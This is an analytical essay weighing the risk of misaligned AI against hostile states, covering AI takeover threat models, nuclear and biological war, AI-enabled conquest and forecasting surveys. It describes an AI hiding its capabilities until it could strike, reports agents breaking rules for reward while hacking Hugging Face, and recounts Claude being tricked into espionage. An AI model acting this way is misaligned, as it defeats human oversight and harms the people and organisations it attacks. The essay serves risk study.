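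An AI would probably dominate people only if it were strong enough to control them but weak enough for their labour to be useful or their resistance to be a threat, a range Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A much stronger AI would have little reason to control anyone, but it could still incapacitate people by taking the resources they live on, if its goals were ambitious enough.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom assume, AIs will be radically more capable than people and will seek power without limit. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

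### Would it have any use for people?

Even the worst governments in history needed people. A conqueror wants workers, taxpayers or at least living supporters, and he needs the same air as his victims. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would have no such stake in human survival. If an AI built self-replicating machinery fast enough, its waste and heat could make Earth uninhabitable within months.

An economist might object, citing David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, that even a vastly superior AI could gain from trading with people. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or 100 machines, while a person can produce 1 design or 10 machines. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one design for every machine it makes. If it instead trades half a design for each machine the person makes, it gives up half as much, and the person gets 5 designs an hour instead of 1.

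MIRI replies that the law fails when one side would gain more by overpowering the other than by trading. The person in the example uses land, energy and food. If the AI could use these to make more than ten machines an hour, it would do better to take them. Being able to pull carts did not save most horses after the car arrived.

Bales points out that one nation can often benefit from another's labour more easily through trade than by force. For some time an AI would also need people to run power stations and repair data centres, so killing everyone would destroy the AI too. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. On that view, dependence on people would only delay the danger, but a delay of decades would be very valuable because it would give people time to discover the problem or solve it.

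### Could anyone deter it?

States hold back partly because other states can threaten their cities, their armies and their governments' survival. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself across the internet, which would leave its opponents without an obvious target.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, approaches the question with a model that political scientists use to explain wars. Two sides, A and B, are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything except the fraction *d* that the war destroys. The expected value of fighting is therefore

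$$p(1-d)\ \text{for A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-p)(1-d)\ \text{for B}$$

War's expected values to the two sides add up to 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of the pot that war destroys. That is less than the whole pot, so some peaceful division always leaves both sides better off. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, war is worth 0.4 to each side, and both should prefer any deal that gives each of them more than that.

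So an AI that cared nothing for people might still compromise with them. But wars happen anyway, and Goldstein argues that two of their main causes would be unusually strong between people and such an AI.

The sides might disagree about who would win. Suppose an AI put its own chance of victory at 80% and people put theirs at 60%. If war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, the AI would hold out for 64% of the total and people for 48%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no split would satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because an AI's test scores don't translate into odds of victory, there would be no earlier wars with AIs to learn from, and many people might assume that AIs would always be docile.

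Even if people and the AI agreed on the odds, they might not trust each other to keep a deal while the AI was growing stronger. To use invented figures again, suppose people have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 5% chance next year. Each year has its own pot of 1, and a war this year destroys a fifth of both pots and decides who gets the rest. People could expect 0.64 a year from attacking now, or 1.28 in total. If they wait, the AI could expect 0.76 from a war next year, so it would leave them at most 0.24. Even if it gave them the whole pot this year, they would end up with at most 1.24, which is less than they could expect from attacking now.

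People would therefore do better to attack at once, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig, 2023) similarly warns that an AGI might come to see people as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them.

Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities, measuring them better, and giving AIs a part in democratic institutions. A cap or an off switch would be hard to negotiate with an AI that was already powerful, because agreeing to either would weaken the AI in every later negotiation.

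If a conflict started, the two sides might struggle to limit it. Human enemies have sometimes spared civilians and cities, or stopped at a coastline, because each side had similar things to lose and could recognise the same boundary. An AI might have no civilians, cities or territory.

Deterrence might still work for a while. Bales notes that people would retaliate with whatever AIs they still controlled and that, if several AIs were competing, people might ally with some against others. Whether those AIs would want human allies depends partly on what people could offer them. If humanity also had very destructive weapons that could survive a first strike, an AI might decide that Earth was not worth the risk.

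Goldstein's model applies only to AIs with roughly human levels of power. He sets aside systems far stronger than humanity, because they would no more bargain with us than people bargain with the ants whose hill they step on. In the model, if the stronger side is certain to win (*p* = 1) and loses nothing by fighting (*d* = 0), war is worth everything at stake to it, and the weaker side has nothing to bargain with.

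Rulers also need soldiers who will shoot, officials who will obey and workers to tax, and all of these people can refuse. Rulers grow old, too. Stalin died in 1953, and his successors soon began emptying the labour camps. An AI that could do all the work itself would not need anyone's cooperation, and it would not age.

But a government with advanced AI might escape some of the same limits. Automated soldiers don't mutiny, and an automated economy needs fewer willing workers. North Korea's ruling family has already kept power through two successions without such help. A misaligned AI therefore differs much more from past states than from a future state with advanced AI. This fits Nielsen's view that the power AI gives matters more than whether people or machines wield it.

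### Could humanity recover?

Countries can recover from terrible defeats, as Germany and Japan did after 1945, but MIRI thinks humanity would get no second chance against a misaligned superintelligence. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, which is impossible if the first serious failure kills everyone. MIRI doubts that tests on weaker systems could replace that experience, because a system with no real chance to take over is in a fundamentally different situation from one with such a chance. Similarly, how someone uses power in a board game reveals little about how they would use it in office, especially if they know they are being watched.

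Nielsen thinks the best sceptical response is that society mostly lets people innovate and deals with problems as they arise, as it did when governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Small AI disasters would presumably come before large ones, and people would react. Nielsen expects this approach to work well in the short term but worries that AI will improve too quickly for institutions to adapt. Experts can also be badly wrong about what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

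Thorstad's doubts about rapid growth matter here because the slowdown he expects would probably let people see, and learn from, many failures by systems too weak to do lasting damage. People will learn less if the systems become good at hiding failures before becoming dangerous.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Rendall and colleagues argue that AIs sometimes knowingly break rules to obtain reward. They cite an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute and two reports published in August 2026 after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One is OpenAI's technical report on the attack. The other is an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, into how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated during it.

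Reward is the score an AI receives in training. Developers use it as a stand-in for what they want, so an AI that knowingly breaks a rule to raise its score is pursuing the score rather than what the developers want.

If that is what happened at Hugging Face, the attack is good evidence that an AI's goals can differ from those its makers intended. It also gives some support to the claim about power-seeking, since access to another company's systems would have been useful to the agents only as a means to something else. The agents' collaboration matters too, because Bales thinks the chance of an AI takeover depends partly on whether AIs can coordinate.

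But a high score is a narrow aim, far from the unlimited ambition that would make an AI a threat to humanity. Human hackers break into companies too, so these incidents don't show that AI can outmatch a state. They also don't show whether a much stronger system would need people or whether anyone could deter it.

The Hugging Face attack was also a failure that people survived and could learn from, as those who expect society to fix problems as they arise would have predicted. It doesn't show whether people could recover from a failure by a system strong enough to resist them.

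## How much harm could a hostile state do?

Governments have killed large numbers of people, which misaligned AI has not yet done. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people or more, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons, which nine countries now have. People who rank hostile states first can point to nuclear and biological weapons, which need no new technology. They can also point to world conquest and permanent tyranny, two dangers that depend on AI.

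### Nuclear war

In the most severe modelled scenarios of nuclear war, hunger kills far more people than the bombs. A warhead that explodes over a city can start fires kilometres away. If there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, whose heat carries soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and block sunlight. The land then cools, rainfall changes and crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

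Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* how many people would die in several such wars. Three of their cases show the range of estimates.

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
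| United States and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, which raises the toll. It also assumes that people eat half the grain now fed to animals, and that governments ration food so that as many people as possible survive. Those two assumptions lower the toll, and real governments might do worse.

The critics mainly dispute how high the soot would rise. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the fires from the smallest of these wars in more detail. They found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the world much. Robock and two co-authors replied that the Los Alamos team had chosen a suburban area with too little to burn and had stopped the fire simulation too early. The dispute is hard to settle by experiment because a direct test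 would require burning a modern city.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by Congress, does not choose between the estimates. Its committee ran no models of its own and gave no death toll. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from explosion to famine, and is especially large for the fires and for how people would respond. As an illustration, if the amount of fuel, the share that becomes soot and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere could each be half or double the best guess, the highest estimate of stratospheric soot would be 64 times the lowest.

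The committee thought that some earlier studies had been too extreme. Many assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than countries now have, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when it would more likely fire about half. The largest of the committee's four scenarios has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia and colleagues' worst case. Its members advised researchers to study the range of possible outcomes more and the extreme cases less, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. But the committee's review left out deaths from radioactive fallout, because Congress had not asked it to consider fallout.

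Scientists remain divided over the climate effects of soot (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). But the 360 million direct deaths in the American-Russian case don't depend on soot, and they are well past Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's threshold of 100 million for a catastrophe. The dispute over soot is about whether total deaths would be in the hundreds of millions or the billions.

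Even the worst case in the table would leave more than a billion people alive. Some countries, such as Australia, grow so much food relative to their populations that they could probably feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter, and the soot would eventually clear. Ord says in *The Precipice Revisited* that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, nor a solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. He adds that arsenals are likely to grow, perhaps a great deal. Scientists don't understand the fires, the climate or the behaviour of survivors well, which makes the lack of a known pathway weaker evidence that none exists.

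### Biological weapons

A biological weapon that spreads a contagious disease could in principle reach people whom a nuclear war would miss. The best-documented large programme is the Soviet one. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972, then expanded its work on them under cover of Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the Soviet Union had stockpiled smallpox by the ton.

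In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The Soviet case shows that a government can run a huge illegal biological weapons programme for nearly twenty years and lie about its accidents. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage says the Soviet Union "blatantly violated" the Biological Weapons Convention. He still thinks norms against these weapons have at least slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorists.

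The Soviet Union never used its smallpox in war. A government that released a contagious disease would endanger its own people, unless it had secretly vaccinated them, and would risk nuclear retaliation if anyone traced the attack. So a deliberate release makes most sense for a regime that expects to fall anyway, and an accident may be more likely. Nobody knows how many people an engineered disease could kill. Ord estimates that Covid killed more than 25 million people and does not consider it to have been an existential risk, but nobody had designed it to kill as many people as possible.

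AI might also make states less important as a source of large-scale harm. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, James Fearon expects AGI to put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more terrorists and small groups. If he is right, the worst biological attack might come from a terrorist or small group with no country to protect.

### Conquest with the help of AI

AGI might give a state a decisive strategic advantage that lets it rule the world, whereas nuclear and biological weapons only let it destroy its enemies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this is supposed to work. A country with AGI could automate most labour and put large groups of AIs to work on science, engineering and strategy. Its economy and technology would move ahead of everyone else's, and it could turn that lead into military superiority. If the AIs also improved AI itself, a lead of a few months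 might keep growing until nobody could catch up.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It cites a report that compares the sole owner of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the conquistadors also had many thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. More importantly, the Aztecs could not retaliate by destroying Spanish cities.

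Fearon doubts that AGI would let anyone conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares past wars between great powers to wrestling, where the stronger side won, and war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. On this view, an enormous AI-driven economy would not enable its owner to seize a nuclear-armed rival's territory.

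To escape this, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, with no chance of a full rehearsal. Suppose there are 200 such targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

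$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%, and on average two would survive. The rival could make the attack harder still by adding decoys.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city, and Fearon points out that drug smugglers get past border controls all the time. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to avoid them. A country could also protect its nuclear command systems from hacking by cutting them off more thoroughly from outside networks.

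The calculation above assumes that weapons fail independently, so it is less reassuring if one flaw could disable many at once. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He thinks the world would then have bigger problems, which may be true, but deterrence would still have failed. His argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them. More than half of the world's people live in countries with no nuclear weapons of their own.

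Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead question whether anyone could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. Progress may be gradual, so that a country with AI at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who expect a decisive advantage often imagine that some level of AI would defeat every level below it. The leader would also have to build drones and other weapons in large numbers, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

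Competitors behind the leader in AI have ways to stay close. Improving the best AI may keep getting more expensive, while a competitor can cheaply train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called *distillation*. A state can also steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the fifth level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced government. In 2025 observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three. If theft failed, a frightened rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

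A state might still gain a decisive advantage. AI might improve cyber defence enough to prevent theft, or it could improve so fast that rivals had no time to respond. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the faster AI improved, the greater the danger that its owners would lose control of it, and a government that had lost control would no longer have the advantage. Conquest therefore seems to require a rather narrow combination of events, in which one country's AI improves too fast for rivals to respond but slowly enough for its owners to keep control.

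False confidence in such an advantage could still do harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that expecting a lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make a government quicker to launch its own missiles in a crisis. An article in Lawfare argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if it doesn't, the danger is grave whoever wins.

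### Rule that never ends

A conquest would matter most if it could not be reversed. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why no totalitarian regime has lasted. He points mainly to foreign defeat and change from the top, since such regimes are good at preventing popular revolt. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed after their dictators died and less committed people replaced them. The existence of freer and richer countries also gave leaders a reason to doubt their own system.

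Caplan therefore worried most about a totalitarian world government, which would have no foreign enemies and no better-off neighbours. He also thought technology might remove other weaknesses of totalitarian rule. Better surveillance could expose dissent earlier, and treatments that extended leaders' lives could delay the succession.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove nearly all of these causes. A regime could rely on many identical copies of an AI that understood and shared its aims, rather than on a mortal ruler. Error correction, the technique that keeps files intact on a disk, would stop those aims from drifting. If officials or later AIs disagreed about what the founders wanted, they could restart an old copy and ask it. The paper concludes that such an institution, served by automated soldiers and workers, could probably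 pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

That conclusion depends on two demanding conditions. The regime's rulers would have to solve the alignment problem so that their AGI reliably did what they wanted. The regime would also have to be safe from being overthrown by outside powers, which would require either world domination or an agreement among the great powers to leave one another alone. The researchers also describe what would be possible, which a dictator might not choose. Many rulers like to change their minds, and one who gave a machine unchangeable goals might find that he had described his own views badly.

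Even so, the possibility of permanent tyranny is the strongest part of the case for putting hostile states first, because it would be an existential catastrophe. It also makes the fall of past regimes less reassuring, since they fell for reasons that may no longer apply. How such a future would compare with extinction is a separate question.

### Does China want to rule the world?

A nuclear war could begin by mistake between governments with no aggressive aims, but world conquest requires a government that wants it, or would at least take the opportunity. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that wars of conquest still happen. But most warnings about an AI race concern China, and they often don't distinguish between three outcomes that differ greatly in likelihood and harm.

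In the first scenario, China uses AI to overthrow or control Western governments. China's record offers limited support for this fear. It has one acknowledged military base abroad, in Djibouti, and one mutual defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has hundreds of bases and a worldwide network of allies. China officially spends about 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote in *On China* that Americans feel obliged to spread their values, whereas the Chinese do not try to convert others.

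Since 1949 China has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. People who consider China unaggressive say that these were border conflicts, or in Korea's case a war on China's border, and that the last major one was in 1979. But a country can conquer a great deal of territory by attacking only its neighbours. China also claims Taiwan, which Beijing regards as unfinished business from a civil war, so an invasion might be little guide to whether it would attack distant countries such as France or Canada. It would still be a catastrophe for Taiwan's 23 million people, and it could draw the United States into the war.

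A bigger problem is that a weak country with large ambitions may behave much like a peaceful one. This is the strategy in the slogan "hide your strength, bide your time", often attributed to the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a peaceful China would have behaved as China has, and an 80% chance that a patient but ambitious China would have. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should then raise their estimate that China is peaceful from 50% to only about 54%.

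Countries can also change as they grow stronger. In 1895 the United States had a huge industrial economy, a small army and little history of fighting overseas. Within four years it had taken the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam from Spain. A partial counterexample is that in the 1940s the United States alone had atomic bombs and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs at first, and its monopoly lasted only four years.

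The second outcome is that the West loses something like a cold war. China becomes richer and more admired, and other countries copy its institutions, much as many once copied American ones. This is close to what Andreessen fears. It could happen without an invasion, and China could make it worse by selling friendly dictators AI systems for mass surveillance. Yet countries that copied China could later change course, unless the technology also made their governments impossible to remove.

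In the third outcome, the Communist Party uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow at home. This seems the most plausible of the three, since the party already censors the internet and watches its critics, and it would not need to defeat anyone abroad. It would be a disaster for many of China's 1.4 billion people, but it would not threaten Americans militarily unless their government had been planning to overthrow the party. It would threaten humanity's long-term future mainly if China also came to control much of what people did later, for example by settling space.

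People who argue for racing China often justify the urgency with the first outcome but cite evidence of the third. A government's repression of its own citizens is some reason not to trust it with power over foreigners, but it isn't evidence that the government plans conquest.

There is good evidence of lesser hostile acts, such as spying with AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model Claude to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each operation. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

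This is a clear example of misuse, and it shows how a state could benefit from advanced AI without winning any race to develop it, since the hackers used an American company's product. But the campaign was espionage, which the United States also conducts on a large scale, and it is weak evidence about conquest. Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret, so the hackers still had to check its work. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to verify its account.

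### War as a risk factor

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord calls war between great powers an existential risk factor. Governments at war develop weapons they otherwise wouldn't, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, and they take risks that would seem reckless in peacetime. War also destroys the trust they would need to manage pandemics or AI together.

He estimated the size of this effect by asking how much of the total risk would disappear if everyone knew that the great powers would not fight this century. His rough answer was a tenth. Since he put the total chance of existential catastrophe over the century at one in six, great-power war accounted for

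$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{60}$$

or about 1.7 percentage points. That is more than he assigned to most of the individual dangers in the book, including nuclear war and climate change. Both inputs are personal judgements, so the result is only as good as they are.

Ord also wrote in the book that a great-power war that decade seemed "almost unthinkable". After Russia invaded Ukraine, he judged that nuclear powers had come substantially closer to nuclear war than anyone had expected when he was writing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in early 2026 and could not be renewed again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it, and experts were leaving the field.

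## What do probability estimates say, and can they support a ranking?

The best-known estimates are in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. If he is right, unaligned AI is about a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe.

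Other researchers have asked groups of people similar questions. Aird (2020) collected many of the results in a database, including a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024) reports estimates from nuclear experts and superforecasters about nuclear weapons alone.

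The table gives Ord's own figures and each group's median.

| Who | Year | Outcome | Period | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants | 2008 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 5% | 1% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% | 0.1% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% | 4% |
| 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts, each on their own subject | 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 12% | 8% |
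| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| 29 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts, each on their own subject | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% | 0.55% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Next 100 years | 5% | Not asked |
| 110 nuclear experts | 2024 | Over 10 million deaths | By 2045 | Not asked | 5% |
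| 41 superforecasters | 2024 | Over 10 million deaths | By 2045 | Not asked | 1% |

Comparing estimates down a column can mislead because the outcomes differ so much. Ten million deaths is about an eightieth of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, and Ord's existential catastrophe includes permanent tyranny. Comparing AI with nuclear war within a row is safer.

### How Ord arrived at a hundred to one

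Ord explained both figures in an interview that Aird quotes. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end human potential at 2%.

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$$

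Ord thinks that superhuman AI is ten times as likely as a full-scale nuclear war, and that humanity is ten times as likely to lose its future if the AI arrives as it is if the war happens. Together, these beliefs make his estimate of the risk from AI a hundred times higher. Someone could accept only one of them and get a ratio of ten to one.

All four inputs are personal judgements. Ord warned in the book that each final estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size would not change his ranking, since a third of his figure for AI is still eleven times as large as triple his figure for nuclear war. But Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found a factor of three surprisingly confident for such a subject. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, the two dangers might be equal. Another contributor to Aird's database, the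 AI researcher Paul Christiano, said of his own estimates: "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

In 2024, Ord judged that nuclear risk had gone up and that the news about AI was mixed. He was reassured that language models were not inherently agents, unlike the game-playing systems that led the field when he wrote the book, and that they had read a vast amount about human values. But the largest companies in the world had begun to race each other. He gave no new probabilities because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had moved that far. Companies have since built many agents out of language models, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so his point about agency is now less reassuring.

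### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that participants would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and agree on good predictions.

Participants forecast individually, then worked in teams through a four-stage process in which they compared forecasts, argued in writing and revised their estimates. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the organisers offered prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

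It was harder to pay forecasters for accuracy, because few would be motivated by a prize awarded in 2100, and they could not collect one for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters gave their own probability and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose guesses were closest scored highest. This encourages forecasters to think hard about which arguments others will find convincing, but it rewards them for predicting opinions that may be wrong.

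The superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried about AI than the other participants. Hadshar and the institute report that the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, gave a median 0.088% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Superforecasters also outscored experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity more than insight.

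### The order changes with the threshold

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure shows why. The results are approximate, because the ratio of two medians may differ from the median of the individual ratios.

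$$\text{AI: } \frac{0.38}{2.13} \approx 18\% \qquad\qquad \text{nuclear war: } \frac{0.074}{4} \approx 1.9\%$$

The superforecasters thought that about one AI catastrophe in six would cause human extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. Their teams noted that a war between great powers would hit the Northern Hemisphere harder than the Southern, and that people live on Pacific islands and Arctic tundra that nobody would target. They disagreed about how bad a nuclear winter would be. An AI, by contrast, might hunt for survivors or make the whole planet uninhabitable. Some forecasters doubted this, since millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little from using the resources needed to kill them.

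Which danger comes first on these figures therefore depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that people survive. Suppose extinction is *W* times as bad. Taking the extinction cases out of the catastrophe figures and weighting them by *W* makes the two dangers equal when

$$1.75 + 0.38W = 3.926 + 0.074W$$

which gives a *W* of about 7. Anyone who thinks extinction more than seven times as bad should put AI first. Someone who follows Parfit will think it far more than seven times as bad. Even a person who counts only deaths among the living might agree, because if the average surviving world had lost 12% of its people, extinction would kill about eight times as many. But if the average catastrophe killed 30%, extinction would kill only about three times as many, and nuclear war would come first.

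The experts put AI first at both thresholds, but this is not really a ranking, because AI experts estimated the risk from AI and nuclear experts estimated the risk from nuclear war. Specialists may overrate the danger they study, and one panel may be more pessimistic in general than the other. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others.

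Still, the experts and the superforecasters both rate AI as about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, even though the experts' estimates for both risks are seven or eight times as high. People can therefore disagree widely about how large two risks are and still agree about which is larger. The ratio in Ord's estimates is much higher, at a hundred, although his estimates cover more than extinction.

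The ranking also depends on the period. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5% and of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, and they thought nuclear war the likelier cause even of extinction by then. The experts also thought a nuclear catastrophe likelier by 2030, at 1% against 0.35%, but an AI catastrophe likelier by 2050. A government that cares mainly about the next few years could therefore rank the dangers differently from one that cares about the century, even if both used the same forecasts. The forecasts date from October 2022, though, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

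The participants' spending priorities did not simply follow their probabilities. When the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 between the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. It also asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these dangers. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. They may have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money overall but that AI was underfunded.

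### How much the wording matters

The 2024 nuclear study's estimate is hard to reconcile with the tournament's. The study's superforecasters gave a 1% chance to a nuclear event killing more than 10 million people by 2045. Two years earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance to a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. Any event that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the lower threshold should have the higher probability. The tournament's extra five years explain only part of the difference. The two groups may simply disagree, but a ranking based on a two-to-one gap could disappear with a different panel.

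The nuclear experts in the 2024 study thought such an event was five times as likely as the superforecasters did. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, a summary of the study, names tension between NATO and Russia as the most likely trigger.

Grace and colleagues' survey shows a similar problem. Some researchers estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that people's *inability to control* advanced AI would do so, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have produced the lower answer. Mentioning loss of control probably made it easier to imagine.

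The largest effect of this kind comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. People who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a millionth as high as those of people who answered in percentages. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* asked whether the high figures for AI were therefore just a result of asking for percentages. An employee of the institute answered that experts already had considered views and that superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities. That seems right, but even an effect a thousand times weaker in these groups would multiply their estimates by a thousand.

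### The missing row for hostile states

None of these studies gives a separate estimate for hostile states. Forecasters mostly sort catastrophes by the weapon or technology involved, and a state could be behind several of them. The 2008 survey comes closest, with a question about extinction through "wars (including civil wars)". Aird gives the median answer as 4%, only one percentage point below the figure for superintelligent AI. But the survey was informal and is now old, and some wars don't involve a hostile state.

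One can piece together a row for hostile states from Ord's figures, with some guesswork. It would include nuclear war and part of the risk from engineered pandemics, which a terrorist or a careless laboratory could also start. Lock-in is harder to separate out because Ord grouped dystopian futures with nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments as "other" human-made risks, at 1 in 50 altogether. His 1 in 10 for unaligned AI may include misuse of AI. He mostly discusses an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse, and Aird couldn't tell whether the estimate includes it.

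The shares in the next table are invented, to show how the result depends on them.

| Part of the row | Ord's figure | States to blame for little | States to blame for a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | All: 0.1% | All: 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | A tenth: 0.33% | Half: 1.67% |
| "Other" risks, including dystopia | 2% | A quarter: 0.5% | Three-quarters: 1.5% |
| Misuse, taken out of unaligned AI | 10% | None: 0% | A fifth: 2% |
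| **Hostile states** | | **0.93%** | **5.27%** |
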